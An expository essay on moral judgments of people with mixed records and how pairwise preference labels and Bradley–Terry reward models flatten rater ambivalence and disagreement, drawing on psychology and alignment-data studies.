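Participants blamed people less for doing harm and then good than for doing the same things in reverse, an effect called temporal asymmetry (effect size about 0.6). This counts against the rescuer, who saved people first. But the wording may have made the effect larger. In the scenario where the donation came first, Riley used plastic "since" last week's donation had offset it, which sounds like using a good deed as permission. The rescuer did not treat the earlier rescue as permission for the massacre,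 so order alone may matter less than the experiment suggests.

Act congruency means that a good deed offsets more blame when it directly counteracts the harm. Picking up litter in the neighbourhood where one dropped it reduced blame slightly more than picking it up in a different city. Mowing a neighbour's lawn reduced blame about as much as picking up litter in a different city, with no statistically reliable difference. Johnson and Ahn had matched these two kinds of deed on how much good they did, using earlier ratings from 50 other people. Saving lives is the opposite of taking them, but the rescuer's case is closer to picking up litter in a different city, because the rescuer saved one group and killed another, and none of the sixty rescues repaired any of the harm in the village.

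### Deeds as evidence of character

Participants may have blamed someone who had cancelled out the harm because of what the harmful act revealed about them. Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2014) propose in *A Person-Centered Approach to Moral Judgment* that people often respond less to an act's effects than to what it reveals about the person. In *Moral contamination*, Protzko and Schooler (2023) describe an experiment by Uhlmann and others in which participants thought it worse to punch somebody in the face than to utter a racial slur in private, but thought the person who uttered the slur was the worse person.

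If deeds are evidence of character, the rater uses them to infer whether a person is good or bad, rather than adding up the good and harm done. Suppose a rater initially thinks a stranger is equally likely to be good or bad. The rater also believes that a bad person is 1,000 times as likely as a good one to order a massacre, and that a good person is ten times as likely as a bad one to carry out such a rescue. If the stranger has ordered a massacre and carried out one rescue, the odds are 100 to 1 that the stranger is bad. With three rescues the odds are even, and with four they are 10 to 1 that the stranger is good.

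So enough rescues would redeem the person here too, if each provided new evidence. In practice, the rater learns less from a second rescue than from the first, because they already know that the person will take risks for others. Similarly, they learn little more about somebody who picks up four pounds of litter than about somebody who picks up two. That would explain diminishing sensitivity. Order can matter because a later deed may show that a person has changed or feels remorse.

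Johnson and Ahn found several signs of this reasoning. Participants' opinions of each person's character followed much the same pattern as their ratings of blame. In a later experiment, people who had read only neutral information about someone rated that person's character at 1.6 on the scale from −5 to 5. People therefore think somewhat well of a stranger by default, and a good deed that brings a wrongdoer's rating back to zero still leaves it below a stranger's. Net harm and judgments of character both helped predict which of the ten scenarios drew the most blame, but ten scenarios are very few for separating such closely related explanations.

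The person-centred account could also fit many different results. Johnson and Ahn acknowledge that it predicts nothing about blame until someone specifies how people infer character. Earlier research on first impressions suggested that early deeds would count most, while research on hypocrisy suggested the opposite. If the effect of order had gone the other way, the account could have explained that too.

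Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal compared the detective's kind of reasoning with several kinds of averaging. In their second study, 149 young adults recruited in Colombia read eight pieces of information about a person, a random mix of good, bad and irrelevant behaviour. After each piece, some rated how good the person was and others how bad, from 0 to 100. A version of the detective's rule that exaggerated high probabilities of virtue best fitted the goodness ratings, while an average with extra weight on the first and last items best fitted the badness ratings.

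If people used different rules to answer "How good is this person?" and "How bad is this person?", one answer would not simply be the reverse of the other, and that would matter for preference data. But the evidence for different rules is weak. The most credible rule for badness was only marginally more credible than the next, a detective's rule. In the first study, which never mixed good and bad behaviour, the best rule for goodness had a typical error of 0.306 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.320 for a random model. We can infer little from such small differences about how anyone would judge the rescuer.

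The person-centred account also raises the question of what an overall verdict is for. Landy and Adriazola propose that judgments of character track how much associating with the person is likely to help or harm the one judging. On that view, a low score for the rescuer is a warning to avoid them. It needn't measure what the rescuer deserves or how much good the rescue did, and it has little practical use when the person died a century ago.

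### Judging a single deed by the person's past

Every rule so far assumes that a rater first gives each deed a value and then combines the values. Protzko and Schooler tested whether a deed keeps its value when people learn who did it. Their participants read about Leonard, who runs into a burning building on impulse to save a child's kitten. Some learned nothing else about him, while others learned that he had raped and assaulted seven women.

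In the first experiment, 68 participants rated how moral the rescue was on a scale up to 7. The average was 6.2 when the rescuer was the unknown man and 5.4 when he was the rapist. A repeat with 247 people found a smaller difference, 5.2 versus 4.7. Suspicion about Leonard's motives didn't explain the pattern. In another version, 84 percent of those who read about the rapist accepted that he had no ulterior motive, and the difference remained when the researchers excluded those who didn't. The researchers also report a repeat with 206 participants that found no effect.

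A larger experiment, with 1,512 participants, varied both the man's past and his good deed. The worse his past, the less credit he received for giving a homeless person a penny, holding a door for an elderly woman or chasing a thief who had stolen a purse. His past made no reliable difference when he pulled a child out of the path of a car, but average ratings for that deed were above 6.2 out of 7 whatever his past, which left little room for differences to show. Still, that deed is the most like the rescuer's, and participants gave a serial rapist nearly full credit for it.

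Protzko and Schooler also looked for the reverse effect. Participants read about Leonard, who got angry at a child for running into him and shoved the child hard enough to break the child's arm. They judged the act about equally immoral and blameworthy whether they were told that Leonard was a rapist, that he volunteered at a homeless shelter, or nothing about him. The experiment could have missed a small effect because it split 206 people across six versions.

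Judgments of Leonard himself followed a different pattern. On a scale where 7 meant a very bad person, the rapist who shoved the child scored 6.8, the unknown man 5.7 and the volunteer 5.1. The difference between the volunteer and the unknown man was not statistically reliable, so the volunteering did little to improve how people judged him. People did think the volunteer was less likely than the other two to shove a child deliberately again.

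These results support part of what the ledger argument assumes. They suggest that people would assign full blame for a massacre regardless of who ordered it, and would still give most or all of the credit for a life-saving rescue. They would give less credit for smaller kindnesses, so a rater who knew about the massacre might not give the rescuer the same +1 as the neighbour for driving an old man to hospital. However, the experiments always mentioned the bad past before the good deed, so it is unclear whether people would take credit away from a rescue after learning of a massacre two years later.

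### From litter to massacres

Most of this evidence comes from small wrongs. In several of Johnson and Ahn's scenarios, the good deed undoes the damage, but no amount of good can undo the harm to people who have been shot. Johnson and Ahn also found that people did not assign more blame in scenarios where they held more absolute views, such as that an act is equally wrong however much of it happens. But the scenarios they describe involve plastic, litter and carbon emissions. Many people who accept trade-offs over plastic may think that nothing could offset a massacre, and a ceiling may describe their judgments better than any average.

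Researchers who used grave crimes have usually asked a narrower question. Participants in the survey about murder said what it would take for a murderer to be forgiven, and Protzko and Schooler mostly asked about one deed at a time. In experiments by Oden and Anderson, which Birnbaum mentions, participants judged the badness of groups of criminals. Adding mispredicted their judgments in the same direction as in Birnbaum's own data, but the groups contained no heroes. The closest matches to the rescuer are the profiles by Zhang and colleagues that combine one extremely good act with one extremely bad one.

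None of these experiments used a real historical figure. Participants learned a few facts, sometimes only two, about an invented person and gave a rating moments later. People who judge Paul Aussaresses may already have opinions about France or Algeria, and may have known him as a war hero for decades before he described the torture. Johnson and Ahn cite a finding that people give far more weight to deeds near the end of someone's life than to earlier ones. This could affect judgments of Aussaresses, a general whose best-known good deeds came first and who spoke publicly about the torture in his eighties.

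The participants are also a narrow group. Birnbaum's were students in California around 1970. Johnson and Ahn make no claim about people outside Western countries, and note that Mechanical Turk workers are more politically liberal than Americans in general. Barbosa and Jiménez-Leal's Colombian sample is an exception, but its participants were young. A developer's raters may come from very different places, including countries where many people remember a civil war. These experiments give no basis for guessing how such people would weigh a rescue against a massacre.

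## Mixed feelings in one rater and disagreement between raters

Suppose a developer asks ten raters whether the rescuer or the bystander is the better person, and five choose each. The raters may all be ambivalent, which means that each has strong positive and strong negative evaluations of the same thing. In this case, each admires the rescue, is horrified by the massacre, and could have chosen either person. The split may instead reflect rater disagreement, with five sure that saving sixty people makes the rescuer better and five just as sure that nobody who ordered a massacre could be. Or the raters may be indifferent, with no strong feelings about either person, and choose one just to reach the next question.

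The votes alone don't reveal which explanation is right. Assume that torn and indifferent raters choose the rescuer half the time, while members of one camp do so 99 percent of the time and members of the other 1 percent. A rater drawn at random from the two camps then chooses the rescuer with probability

0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

If every comparison goes to a new rater, each vote is a fair coin toss in all three cases, so we could not distinguish the cases even with a million votes. The Bradley–Terry model gives the rescuer and the bystander equal scores in all three.

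A "tie" button helps only partly. Members of the two camps wouldn't press it, but torn raters and indifferent raters both might. Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025), in *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, distinguish ties from disagreement, since raters who all choose "tie" agree with one another. They add that the same label covers both options that are roughly equal and options that are impossible to compare.

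### Rating the good and the bad separately

Psychologists faced the problem of recording mixed feelings long before chatbots existed. Thurstone, in *Attitudes Can Be Measured* (1928), placed opinions on a line from strongly in favour to strongly against, with a neutral zone in the middle for indifferent attitudes. People who feel strongly both ways can only be placed in that same zone. Priester and Petty (1996), in *The Gradual Threshold Model of Ambivalence*, give the example of Hamlet, who both longs for death and fears it, so recording his attitude as "neutral" would leave out both feelings.

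The solution was to ask two questions instead of one. People first rate how positive their thoughts and feelings about something are while ignoring anything negative, and then do the reverse. Researchers combine the positive rating, *P*, and the negative rating, *N*, into an index of ambivalence. In 1972 Kaplan proposed taking the total strength of feeling and subtracting how one-sided it is:

Kaplan's index = (*P* + *N*) − |*P* − *N*|

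This always equals twice the smaller rating, so the larger one has no effect. Thompson, Zanna and Griffin argued in 1995 that people are more ambivalent when their feelings are stronger and also when the two sides are closer in strength. Their formula, known as the Griffin index, averages the two ratings before subtracting the gap:

Griffin index = (*P* + *N*)/2 − |*P* − *N*|

Suppose a rater scores good and bad on separate scales from 0 to 10, giving the rescuer 9 on both and the bystander 1 on both. On a single good-to-bad scale, where the bad cancels the good, both people score zero. The Griffin index is 18/2 − 0 = 9 for the rescuer and 2/2 − 0 = 1 for the bystander. The table adds the thief and a second rater, who thinks less of the rescue.

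| Person judged | Good | Bad | Good minus bad | Kaplan's index | Griffin index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescuer | 9 | 9 | 0 | 18 | 9 |
| Bystander | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Rescuer, second rater | 7 | 9 | −2 | 14 | 6 |
| Thief | 1 | 3 | −2 | 2 | 0 |

The rescuer and the thief both get −2 in the last two rows, so a single scale can hide a mixed record even when the score isn't at the midpoint. An ambivalence index also loses information if a developer stores only the index. Ratings of 2 for good and 4 for bad give a Griffin index of 1, the same as the bystander's, even though those ratings lean bad and the bystander's are balanced. Storing both ratings and calculating an index when somebody needs one is safer.

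### Whether the indices match what people feel

Someone might give high ratings for both good and bad without feeling torn, for example because they settled long ago which matters more. Priester and Petty therefore compared several indices with people's own reports. They gave 323 psychology students two questionnaires, about half an hour apart, on six or seven topics, including legal abortion, White Castle hamburgers, neutral-toned wall paint and the students' mothers. In one, the students rated their positive and negative reactions separately. In the other, they reported how conflicted, mixed and indecisive they felt.

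The Griffin index had a correlation of 0.44 with felt conflict, and Kaplan's index had one of 0.41. In two further experiments, 151 students read descriptions of sixteen fictitious people, each with up to seven good traits and up to seven bad ones. Priester and Petty calculated the indices from the numbers of good and bad traits in each description. The correlation was 0.50 for the Griffin index and 0.47 for Kaplan's. Priester and Petty's own formula, which they had designed to fit the first experiment, reached 0.52, which still leaves almost three-quarters of the variation in felt conflict unexplained.

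Felt conflict depended mostly on whichever side was weaker. When someone had at least two bad traits and a larger number of good ones, adding more good traits didn't make the students feel less torn. Each addition to the weaker side increased the conflict, but by less than the one before, so doubling both the good and the bad would much less than double the conflict. How torn a rater feels is therefore a poor guide to how much good and harm a record contains. A rater might feel about as torn over the rescuer as over somebody who saved six people and killed six.

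People can also feel torn because they know too little. Students felt more ambivalent about a person with one good trait and no bad ones than about a person with several good traits. Priester and Petty suggest that the students may have suspected faults nobody had mentioned. A rater could hesitate over the bystander for the same reason, since a description with nothing notable in it may lead the rater to suspect unmentioned faults.

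Riketta (2000), in *Discriminative Validation of Numerical Indices of Attitude Ambivalence*, found a somewhat closer match between calculated and felt ambivalence. A hundred German students each read four traits of an imaginary fellow student, wrote down something the person might do to show each trait, and then rated the person. The Griffin index correlated at 0.62 with felt ambivalence, the highest of six formulas. The positive rating minus the negative rating correlated at 0.82 with how likeable the students found the person, so the separate ratings came close to reproducing the single verdict, although the two ratings can't be recovered from a single verdict.

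Riketta wanted the good and bad traits to be equally extreme, which meant dropping "cruel" and "brutal" because no positive word was extreme enough to match them. Participants therefore judged people who were, for example, helpful and unreliable. We don't know whether the indices work as well for a massacre and a rescue, and the lack of equally extreme positive words suggests that 9 and 9 may be an unusual pair of ratings for the rescuer.

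Raters also give mixed evaluations of chatbot answers when they can rate several qualities separately. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had people rate answers on five qualities. Of the answers that participants rated as emotionally aware, they also rated 20.8 percent as toxic and 33.5 percent as stereotypically biased. Those participants may not have felt torn, since it isn't hard to see an answer as both warm in tone and offensive in content. But a single thumbs up or down would have hidden one of the two judgments.

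### How researchers came to value disagreement

Separate ratings can show that one rater has mixed feelings, but showing that raters disagree with each other requires answers from more than one person. For decades, researchers who built language datasets treated disagreement as error and usually removed it by majority vote. In their 2015 article "Truth is a lie", Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement in a crowd often reflects real ambiguity. In an example from later work, 100 raters judged whether "advances in electronics come in waves" follows from a sentence saying that technological advances generally come in waves. Eighty-two said that it did, 17 that it was neither implied nor contradicted, and one that it was contradicted. The raters differed over how to relate electronics to technology in general, and a majority label would record only the first answer.

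Two later datasets brought this idea to chatbots. For DICES, released in 2023, Aroyo and others recruited a deliberately varied group of raters to judge the safety of conversations with AI. PRISM, released in 2024, collected preferences from 1,500 people in 75 countries. Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving disagreement is an end in itself because it reflects the variety of human values. A developer could reject that moral position and still want to know whether an even split came from ten people with mixed feelings or from two opposing camps, since an answer that satisfies people with mixed feelings might satisfy neither camp.

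### How often raters disagree about chatbot answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, examined individual judgments from two preference datasets. In MultiPref, four raters compared each of about 10,000 pairs of answers and could call one slightly better, significantly better, or tied with the other. Raters favoured different answers in about 39 percent of pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer separately for helpfulness. The researchers inferred preferences from the differences in scores and found conflicts in 24 percent of about 12,000 pairs.

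In 11 percent of MultiPref pairs and 15 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one rater who strongly favoured it. This resembles the pattern of two camps, but most disagreements in these datasets had little to do with morality. In a sample the researchers examined by hand, preferences about length contributed to 38 percent of the MultiPref disagreements and 44 percent of those in HelpSteer2. Formatting and unclear requests were also common causes. We therefore can't infer from the overall rates how often raters would split over the rescuer.

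The study shows how a reward model may treat such a split. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict the raters' combined helpfulness score for each answer. Its scores for the two answers differed by an average of 1.57 points when raters agreed on which was better, 1.34 when they had strong and opposite preferences, and 0.86 when most raters saw a tie. If six of ten raters preferred the rescuer, a developer who kept only the majority label could end up with a model that favors the rescuer nearly as strongly as if all ten had.

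Ali and colleagues recorded much more disagreement. Their 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany each rated five answers about gender-related topics, and the ratings differed in 85.3 percent of cases. But this figure counts any difference on a five-point scale, so a 4 and a 5 count as disagreement. Men rated answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did. People within each demographic group also disagreed about toxicity, with every group scoring between 0.33 and 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Knowing that a rater is a woman or a conservative would therefore not reliably predict that person's ratings.

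Ali and colleagues then used the ratings to train language models. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242 on their measure, compared with 0.158 for majority votes and 0.039 for only unanimous judgments. Averaging the ratings did almost as well, at 0.229, which weakens the evidence for preserving disagreement, because an average doesn't distinguish raters with mixed feelings from raters who disagree with each other. Majority voting and unanimity also leave fewer ratings to train on, which may explain part of their worse results.

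Sometimes raters would be happy with either option. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark each of three answers to a question as acceptable or not, with three participants judging each question. For 79 percent of the 107 questions, at least two answers won majority approval. For example, Malaysia's independence can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Chua and colleagues argue that a forced choice can create a winner among answers that people would all accept.

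The 79 percent figure mainly reflects how readily participants accepted answers. They accepted about 65 percent of all the answers they saw, and if each had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80 percent of questions would still have had two or more answers with majority approval. The participants' written explanations are stronger evidence that their approval was shared and reasoned. Still, they accepted more than one answer 70 percent of the time, and a pairwise comparison would not have recorded that. A rater who compares two accounts of the rescuer's life, one beginning with the rescue and the other with the massacre, may likewise find both acceptable.

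### Why raters might disagree about the rescuer

None of these datasets concentrates on people with mixed moral records, but the studies suggest several reasons why raters might disagree about them. One is that raters may know about different deeds. Someone who knows Paul Aussaresses only from stories about the French resistance will judge him differently from someone who has read his account of torture in Algeria. Giving every rater the same description of what he did would remove much of this disagreement, but adding raters would not, because the new raters would have the same gaps in knowledge.

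Raters may also be answering different questions. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third easy to act on. "Better person" is at least as open to interpretation, since the rescuer ranks above the bystander on some practical questions and below on others. Raters who interpret it differently may not disagree at all, and a more specific question could reveal this.

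Group loyalty is harder to remove. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which young Malaysians split 49 percent to 48 between keeping ethnic privileges and treating everyone equally. But 73 percent of Malay respondents wanted to keep the privileges, while 65 percent of respondents from East Malaysia wanted equal treatment. After a civil war, people from the side the rescuer saved and people from the side the rescuer attacked might divide just as sharply. Researchers could test for loyalty by swapping only the names of the two sides in the description and checking whether a rater's verdict reverses.

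Some raters who know the same facts, interpret the question the same way and have no stake in the war will still disagree because they weigh the deeds differently. More information won't necessarily resolve their disagreement.

Demographic details may be a poor guide to these causes. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of how people's labels vary, found that much of the variation seemed to come from how individual people reacted to particular items, and that neither the raters' characteristics nor the items alone explained it well. A developer who wants to know whether loyalty or weighting divides raters over the rescuer would learn more by asking raters about the rescuer than by asking their age.

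### Raters who disagree with themselves

Many raters give different answers to nearly the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues looked in PRISM for cases where one person had scored two very similar answers to very similar prompts on a 100-point scale. They called the two scores inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart. The median rater was inconsistent in 56.4 percent of these cases.

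When the researchers pooled all 683 pairs, however, only 19.9 percent were inconsistent. The two figures can both be correct only if the raters with the most pairs were much more consistent than the others. A rater with a single similar pair can score only 0 or 100 percent, so the median is an unreliable estimate of how people usually behave. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, people rated how harmful various requests were, and the figures were closer, at 36.7 percent for the median rater and 35.7 percent overall. Even by the overall figures, inconsistency was common in both datasets.

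Some of the inconsistent scores were for identical answers. One rater scored the same chatbot reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues call this a non-attitude, an answer from someone who has no real opinion. The idea comes from the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people's answers to the same political question, asked months apart, were close to random. Someone who has never heard of a historical figure may answer this way when asked whether he was a good man.

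Two other examples are closer to judgments of people. One rater scored the same neutral reply to "Is Kanye a good role model?" at 87 points once and 54 another time. Another rater twice scored a reply agreeing that nobody who leads an insurrection can be a good person, giving it 63 and 85. Ghafouri and colleagues think the first rater may have seen the neutral reply as balanced one time and evasive the other. They call the result a constructed preference, one that a person forms on the spot from whatever considerations come to mind. A torn rater could do the same, choosing the rescuer after thinking about the families who escaped and the bystander after thinking about the village.

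The researchers examined 44 cases of identical content and attributed 57 percent to non-attitudes and 32 percent to constructed preferences. These percentages are less informative than they look because the researchers used the content to choose the category, assigning a case to non-attitudes when it gave people no plausible basis for a preference. With that rule, they predictably classed greetings as non-attitudes and most value-laden questions as constructed preferences. Nobody asked the person who scored the Kanye reply why the two scores differed, or collected separate ratings of its good and bad points.

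### Telling error from disagreement

A sceptic could say that much of this variation is error. People get tired, misread instructions and press the wrong button, and their slips shouldn't be mistaken for differences in moral outlook. *VariErr NLI* (2024) supports this view. Four raters labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether one followed from the other, and explained their answers. Later, they checked their own labels and explanations and one another's. Fewer pairs had more than one surviving label after the raters checked their own work, and fewer still after their peers checked it. The researchers concluded that errors often look like differences of opinion.

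The fall after people checked their own work is the better evidence of error, because someone who rejects their own earlier answer probably made a mistake. A peer may reject a label simply because they disagree with it, so peer checking could remove minority opinions along with errors. In the sample that Zhang, Wang and colleagues examined, errors in the chatbots' answers played a part in only 14 percent of disagreements in MultiPref and 24 percent in HelpSteer2. Those figures don't count raters' own mistakes. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistencies remained among people who passed attention checks and were consistent on clear-cut items, so carelessness can't explain all of them.

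*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to estimate how much each cause contributes. In its model, a label depends on the item's shared meaning, the rater's own interpretation, how difficult the item is for everyone, the rater's general habits, and passing influences such as tiredness. Researchers can't separate these with only one label per item. They can estimate raters' habits if the same people label many items, and how much those people's answers fluctuate if they label some items twice.

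Chew and colleagues tried this on the *VariErr NLI* data. When they counted any departure from the consensus as an error, the variation was greatest between sentence pairs, with a standard deviation of 0.74, compared with 0.30 between raters and 0.22 between rounds of labeling. When they counted a label as an error only if the rater who gave it later rejected it, the standard deviation between raters rose to 1.19 and the one between sentence pairs fell to 0.05. The amount of error in the data therefore depends on whether labels are judged against the group's opinion or the rater's own. The estimates of how raters differ are rough because there were only four of them.

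They also propose checking whether some pairs of raters keep approving each other's labels, after allowing for how strict each person is and how hard the item is. If some pairs do, those raters may belong to groups that share an interpretation. This check could reveal two camps without demographic details, provided the developer knows which rater gave which label.

A developer could ask each rater the same question about the rescuer and the bystander twice, weeks apart, reversing the order of the two people the second time. It could also ask for separate good and bad ratings, and add a few comparisons with an obvious answer, such as the neighbour against someone who ordered a massacre and saved nobody. The table shows what to expect in simple cases.

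| Raters | First votes for the rescuer | Same choice both times | Good and bad ratings of the rescuer | Obvious comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Torn | 50% | About 50% | Both high | Correct |
| Two camps | 50% | About 98% | Often one-sided | Correct |
| Indifferent | 50% | About 50% | Both low | Mostly correct |
| Careless | 50% | About 50% | No clear pattern | Often wrong |

When asked again, torn raters who remember their first choice may repeat it to seem consistent, which would make them look like members of a camp with a settled view. A longer gap between the two questions reduces that risk but gives raters more time to change their minds. A rater can also rate someone high on both good and harm and still be certain which matters more. That rater belongs to a camp on the question of who is better, despite giving the same separate ratings as a torn rater.

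In practice, raters can disagree with each other while each stays consistent. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters judged how similar pairs of chatbot answers were on a five-point scale, and later judged some of the pairs again in reverse order. Each repeat rating was within one point of the original. Yet agreement between raters was modest, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.33 for similarity of meaning and 0.61 for similarity of form. Carelessness would not produce both results, so the raters apparently had steady but different ideas of what makes two answers similar. Raters' ideas of what makes someone good might be equally steady and different.

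Most developers could not run these checks on their existing data. Xu and colleagues note that the major public preference datasets either used one rater per item or combined several judgments into one label. HelpSteer2 initially included only average scores, and the individual ratings were released later. A reward model that predicts a spread of scores also needs individual ratings, and even a wide spread would not show whether raters had mixed feelings or disagreed with each other. Repeating every comparison would be expensive, but Ghafouri and colleagues think even a small set of repeated items would be useful. A developer who cared about mixed records could include comparisons like the one between the rescuer and the bystander in that set.

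## What pairwise and binary labels lose

When a developer keeps only the winner of each comparison, torn raters can leave the same data as two opposing camps. According to the flattening argument, such labels also lose the difference between the rescuer and somebody who has done nothing notable:

1. Raters can tell the rescuer's record from the bystander's.
2. A pairwise comparison or a binary label records a rater's verdict but not the reasons for it.
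3. Training turns the labels into one score for each person.
4. Raters who focus on the rescue push the rescuer's score up and raters who focus on the massacre push it down, so it can end up equal to the bystander's.
5. A model trained on these labels therefore learns to treat the two people alike.

Nobody who has read both descriptions would dispute step 1. Step 2 is true of each label, but a large set of labels can contain information that no single label does. Steps 3 and 4 depend on how training turns choices into scores, which researchers can work out exactly for idealised data. Step 5 is the most doubtful, because a reward model computes scores from text about people, not from a table that lists a score for each person.

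### Hidden context

Two raters can read the same description of the rescuer and choose differently because one was thinking about the families at the border and the other about the village. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything, like these thoughts, that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input. A rater's identity is usually hidden context, because developers pool everyone's labels. The instructions are too, if they differed between raters and the reward model doesn't receive them.

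Their main example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. If the developer trains on everyone's preferences without recording income, the chatbot learns to mention the grants less. This slightly benefits most users but greatly harms the students who needed the information.

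Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested hidden context in a real dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of its comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. The researchers trained one reward model on each half and one on both together, with no record of which instruction the raters had followed. Each model then scored a safe and a harmful answer to each of a set of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52.4 percent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 3.7 percent, and the combined one for 25.1 percent.

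So a reward model can learn two conflicting standards and apply neither consistently. How the model combined them can be worked out mathematically, but not from this result alone, since almost any mixture would fall between 3.7 and 52.4 percent.

### Training ranks options by their average wins

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that when there is hidden context, training with the Bradley–Terry model ranks options by their Borda count, which is an option's average chance of beating the other options in the pool.

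The proof starts from the penalty that training tries to lower. Suppose raters choose A over C with probability *p*, while the reward model predicts that they will do so with probability *q*. If A's score rises slightly, the average penalty for that comparison changes at the rate

*q* − *p*

If the model predicts too few wins for A, *q* is less than *p*, and raising A's score lowers the penalty, while lowering the score helps if the model predicts too many. Training adds up the differences between *p* and *q* over all of A's opponents, so A's score settles where the total number of wins the model predicts for A equals the number A actually gets.

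If we count an option as winning half the time against itself, all the options face the same pool. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an option with a higher score therefore has more predicted wins. Each option's predicted and actual totals match, so it also has more actual wins, and ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by average wins. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the match between predicted and actual wins to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments.

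The theorem assumes that comparisons are unlimited, that every pair is equally common, and that each option can take whatever score fits best. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. Direct preference optimization has the same problem. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that it replaces the explicit reward with an implicit one and still has no theory of whose preferences count.

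### The rescuer among four people

Suppose raters compare the rescuer, the neighbour, the bystander and the thief in every possible pair. In half the judgments, the rater thinks about the rescue and puts the rescuer first, while in the other half, the rater thinks about the massacre and puts the rescuer last. Everyone ranks the neighbour above the bystander and the bystander above the thief. The table shows how often the person in each row beats the person in each column.

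| | Neighbour | Rescuer | Bystander | Thief | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | – | 50% | 100% | 100% | 0.83 |
| Rescuer | 50% | – | 50% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Bystander | 0% | 50% | – | 100% | 0.50 |
| Thief | 0% | 50% | 0% | – | 0.17 |

The rescuer and the bystander tie at 0.5, which step 4 allows. The scores that best fit these choices are about 1.29 for the neighbour, 0 for both the rescuer and the bystander, and −1.29 for the thief.

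Yet the raters treat the two people very differently. The rescuer wins half the time against everybody, whereas the bystander always loses to the neighbour and always beats the thief. Enough comparisons would show this difference, but the fitted scores lose it. They predict that the neighbour would beat either person 78 percent of the time, when the true figures are 50 percent against the rescuer and 100 percent against the bystander. No single score could do much better, since the rescuer's score would have to equal both the neighbour's and the thief's.

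Equal scores for the rescuer and the bystander are accurate if raters who answered in full would say that neither is better. But the model is wrong about the rescuer, who also ordered a massacre, and the thief, who shoplifted. It predicts that the rescuer will be ranked higher 78 percent of the time, but half the judgments rank the rescuer lower.

### Changing who else is in the pool

The tie also depends on who else the raters judged. It could break if the developer added two more thieves, whom raters regard as equal to the first, or two more neighbours instead, even if nobody changed their mind about anyone.

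| Pool | Each neighbour | Rescuer | Bystander | Each thief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original four people | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.17 |
| With two more thieves | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| With two more neighbours | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

When the data includes more thieves, the bystander scores higher than the rescuer, and the fitted scores imply that raters would choose the bystander about 71 percent of the time. Including more neighbours instead gives the rescuer the same advantage. Raters who compare the two directly still split evenly in both cases. A developer who happened to collect many stories about petty theft would get a model that scores bystanders above rescuers, even though no rater held that view more firmly.

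Halpern and colleagues mention a classic criticism of the Borda count, that it can favour bland options over distinctive ones that attract both strong support and strong opposition. The example suggests a qualification, that blandness helps when the alternatives are poor. The rescuer gets 0.5 in every pool, while the bystander scores well among thieves and badly among neighbours.

Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, produced a similar effect with chatbot answers. They had a language model write many descriptions of Paris and play the part of raters who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. A reward model trained on the original comparisons gave its highest scores to descriptions of romance. When the researchers added near-copies of some descriptions, the highest scores went to descriptions of art instead. The researchers simulated the raters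 and built the case to show the problem, so we can't infer from it how often near-copies change the outcome in practice. Near-copies may well be common, since a language model asked the same question repeatedly tends to produce similar answers.

Procaccia and colleagues propose reducing an option's weight as its number of close neighbours grows. If the three thieves together counted as much as one, the rescuer and the bystander would tie again. But the developer then has to decide what makes two people similar. Three shoplifters are near-copies, but it's less clear whether a shoplifter and a tax cheat are.

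How developers combine votes matters even more for the rescuer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers collect several votes on each comparison and keep only the majority's answer. Training then ranks options by how many of these majority contests they win. If 51 percent of judgments focus on the rescue, the rescuer wins all three contests and ranks first, but at 49 percent the rescuer loses all three and ranks below the thief. Under the ordinary Borda count, the rescuer's score would fall only from 0.51 to 0.49. *Differential Voting* (2026) argues that the penalty formula determines which voting rule a reward model follows, so developers can change the ranking by changing the formula, without collecting new labels.

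*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that training respects the majority's ranking when each comparison has only one rater, but the majority is then a single person. The rescuer's rank therefore depends on three judgments that are each like a coin toss. If a different rater judges each of the three pairs, the rescuer has a one-in-eight chance of winning them all and finishing first, and the same chance of losing them all and finishing last.

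### Yes-or-no labels

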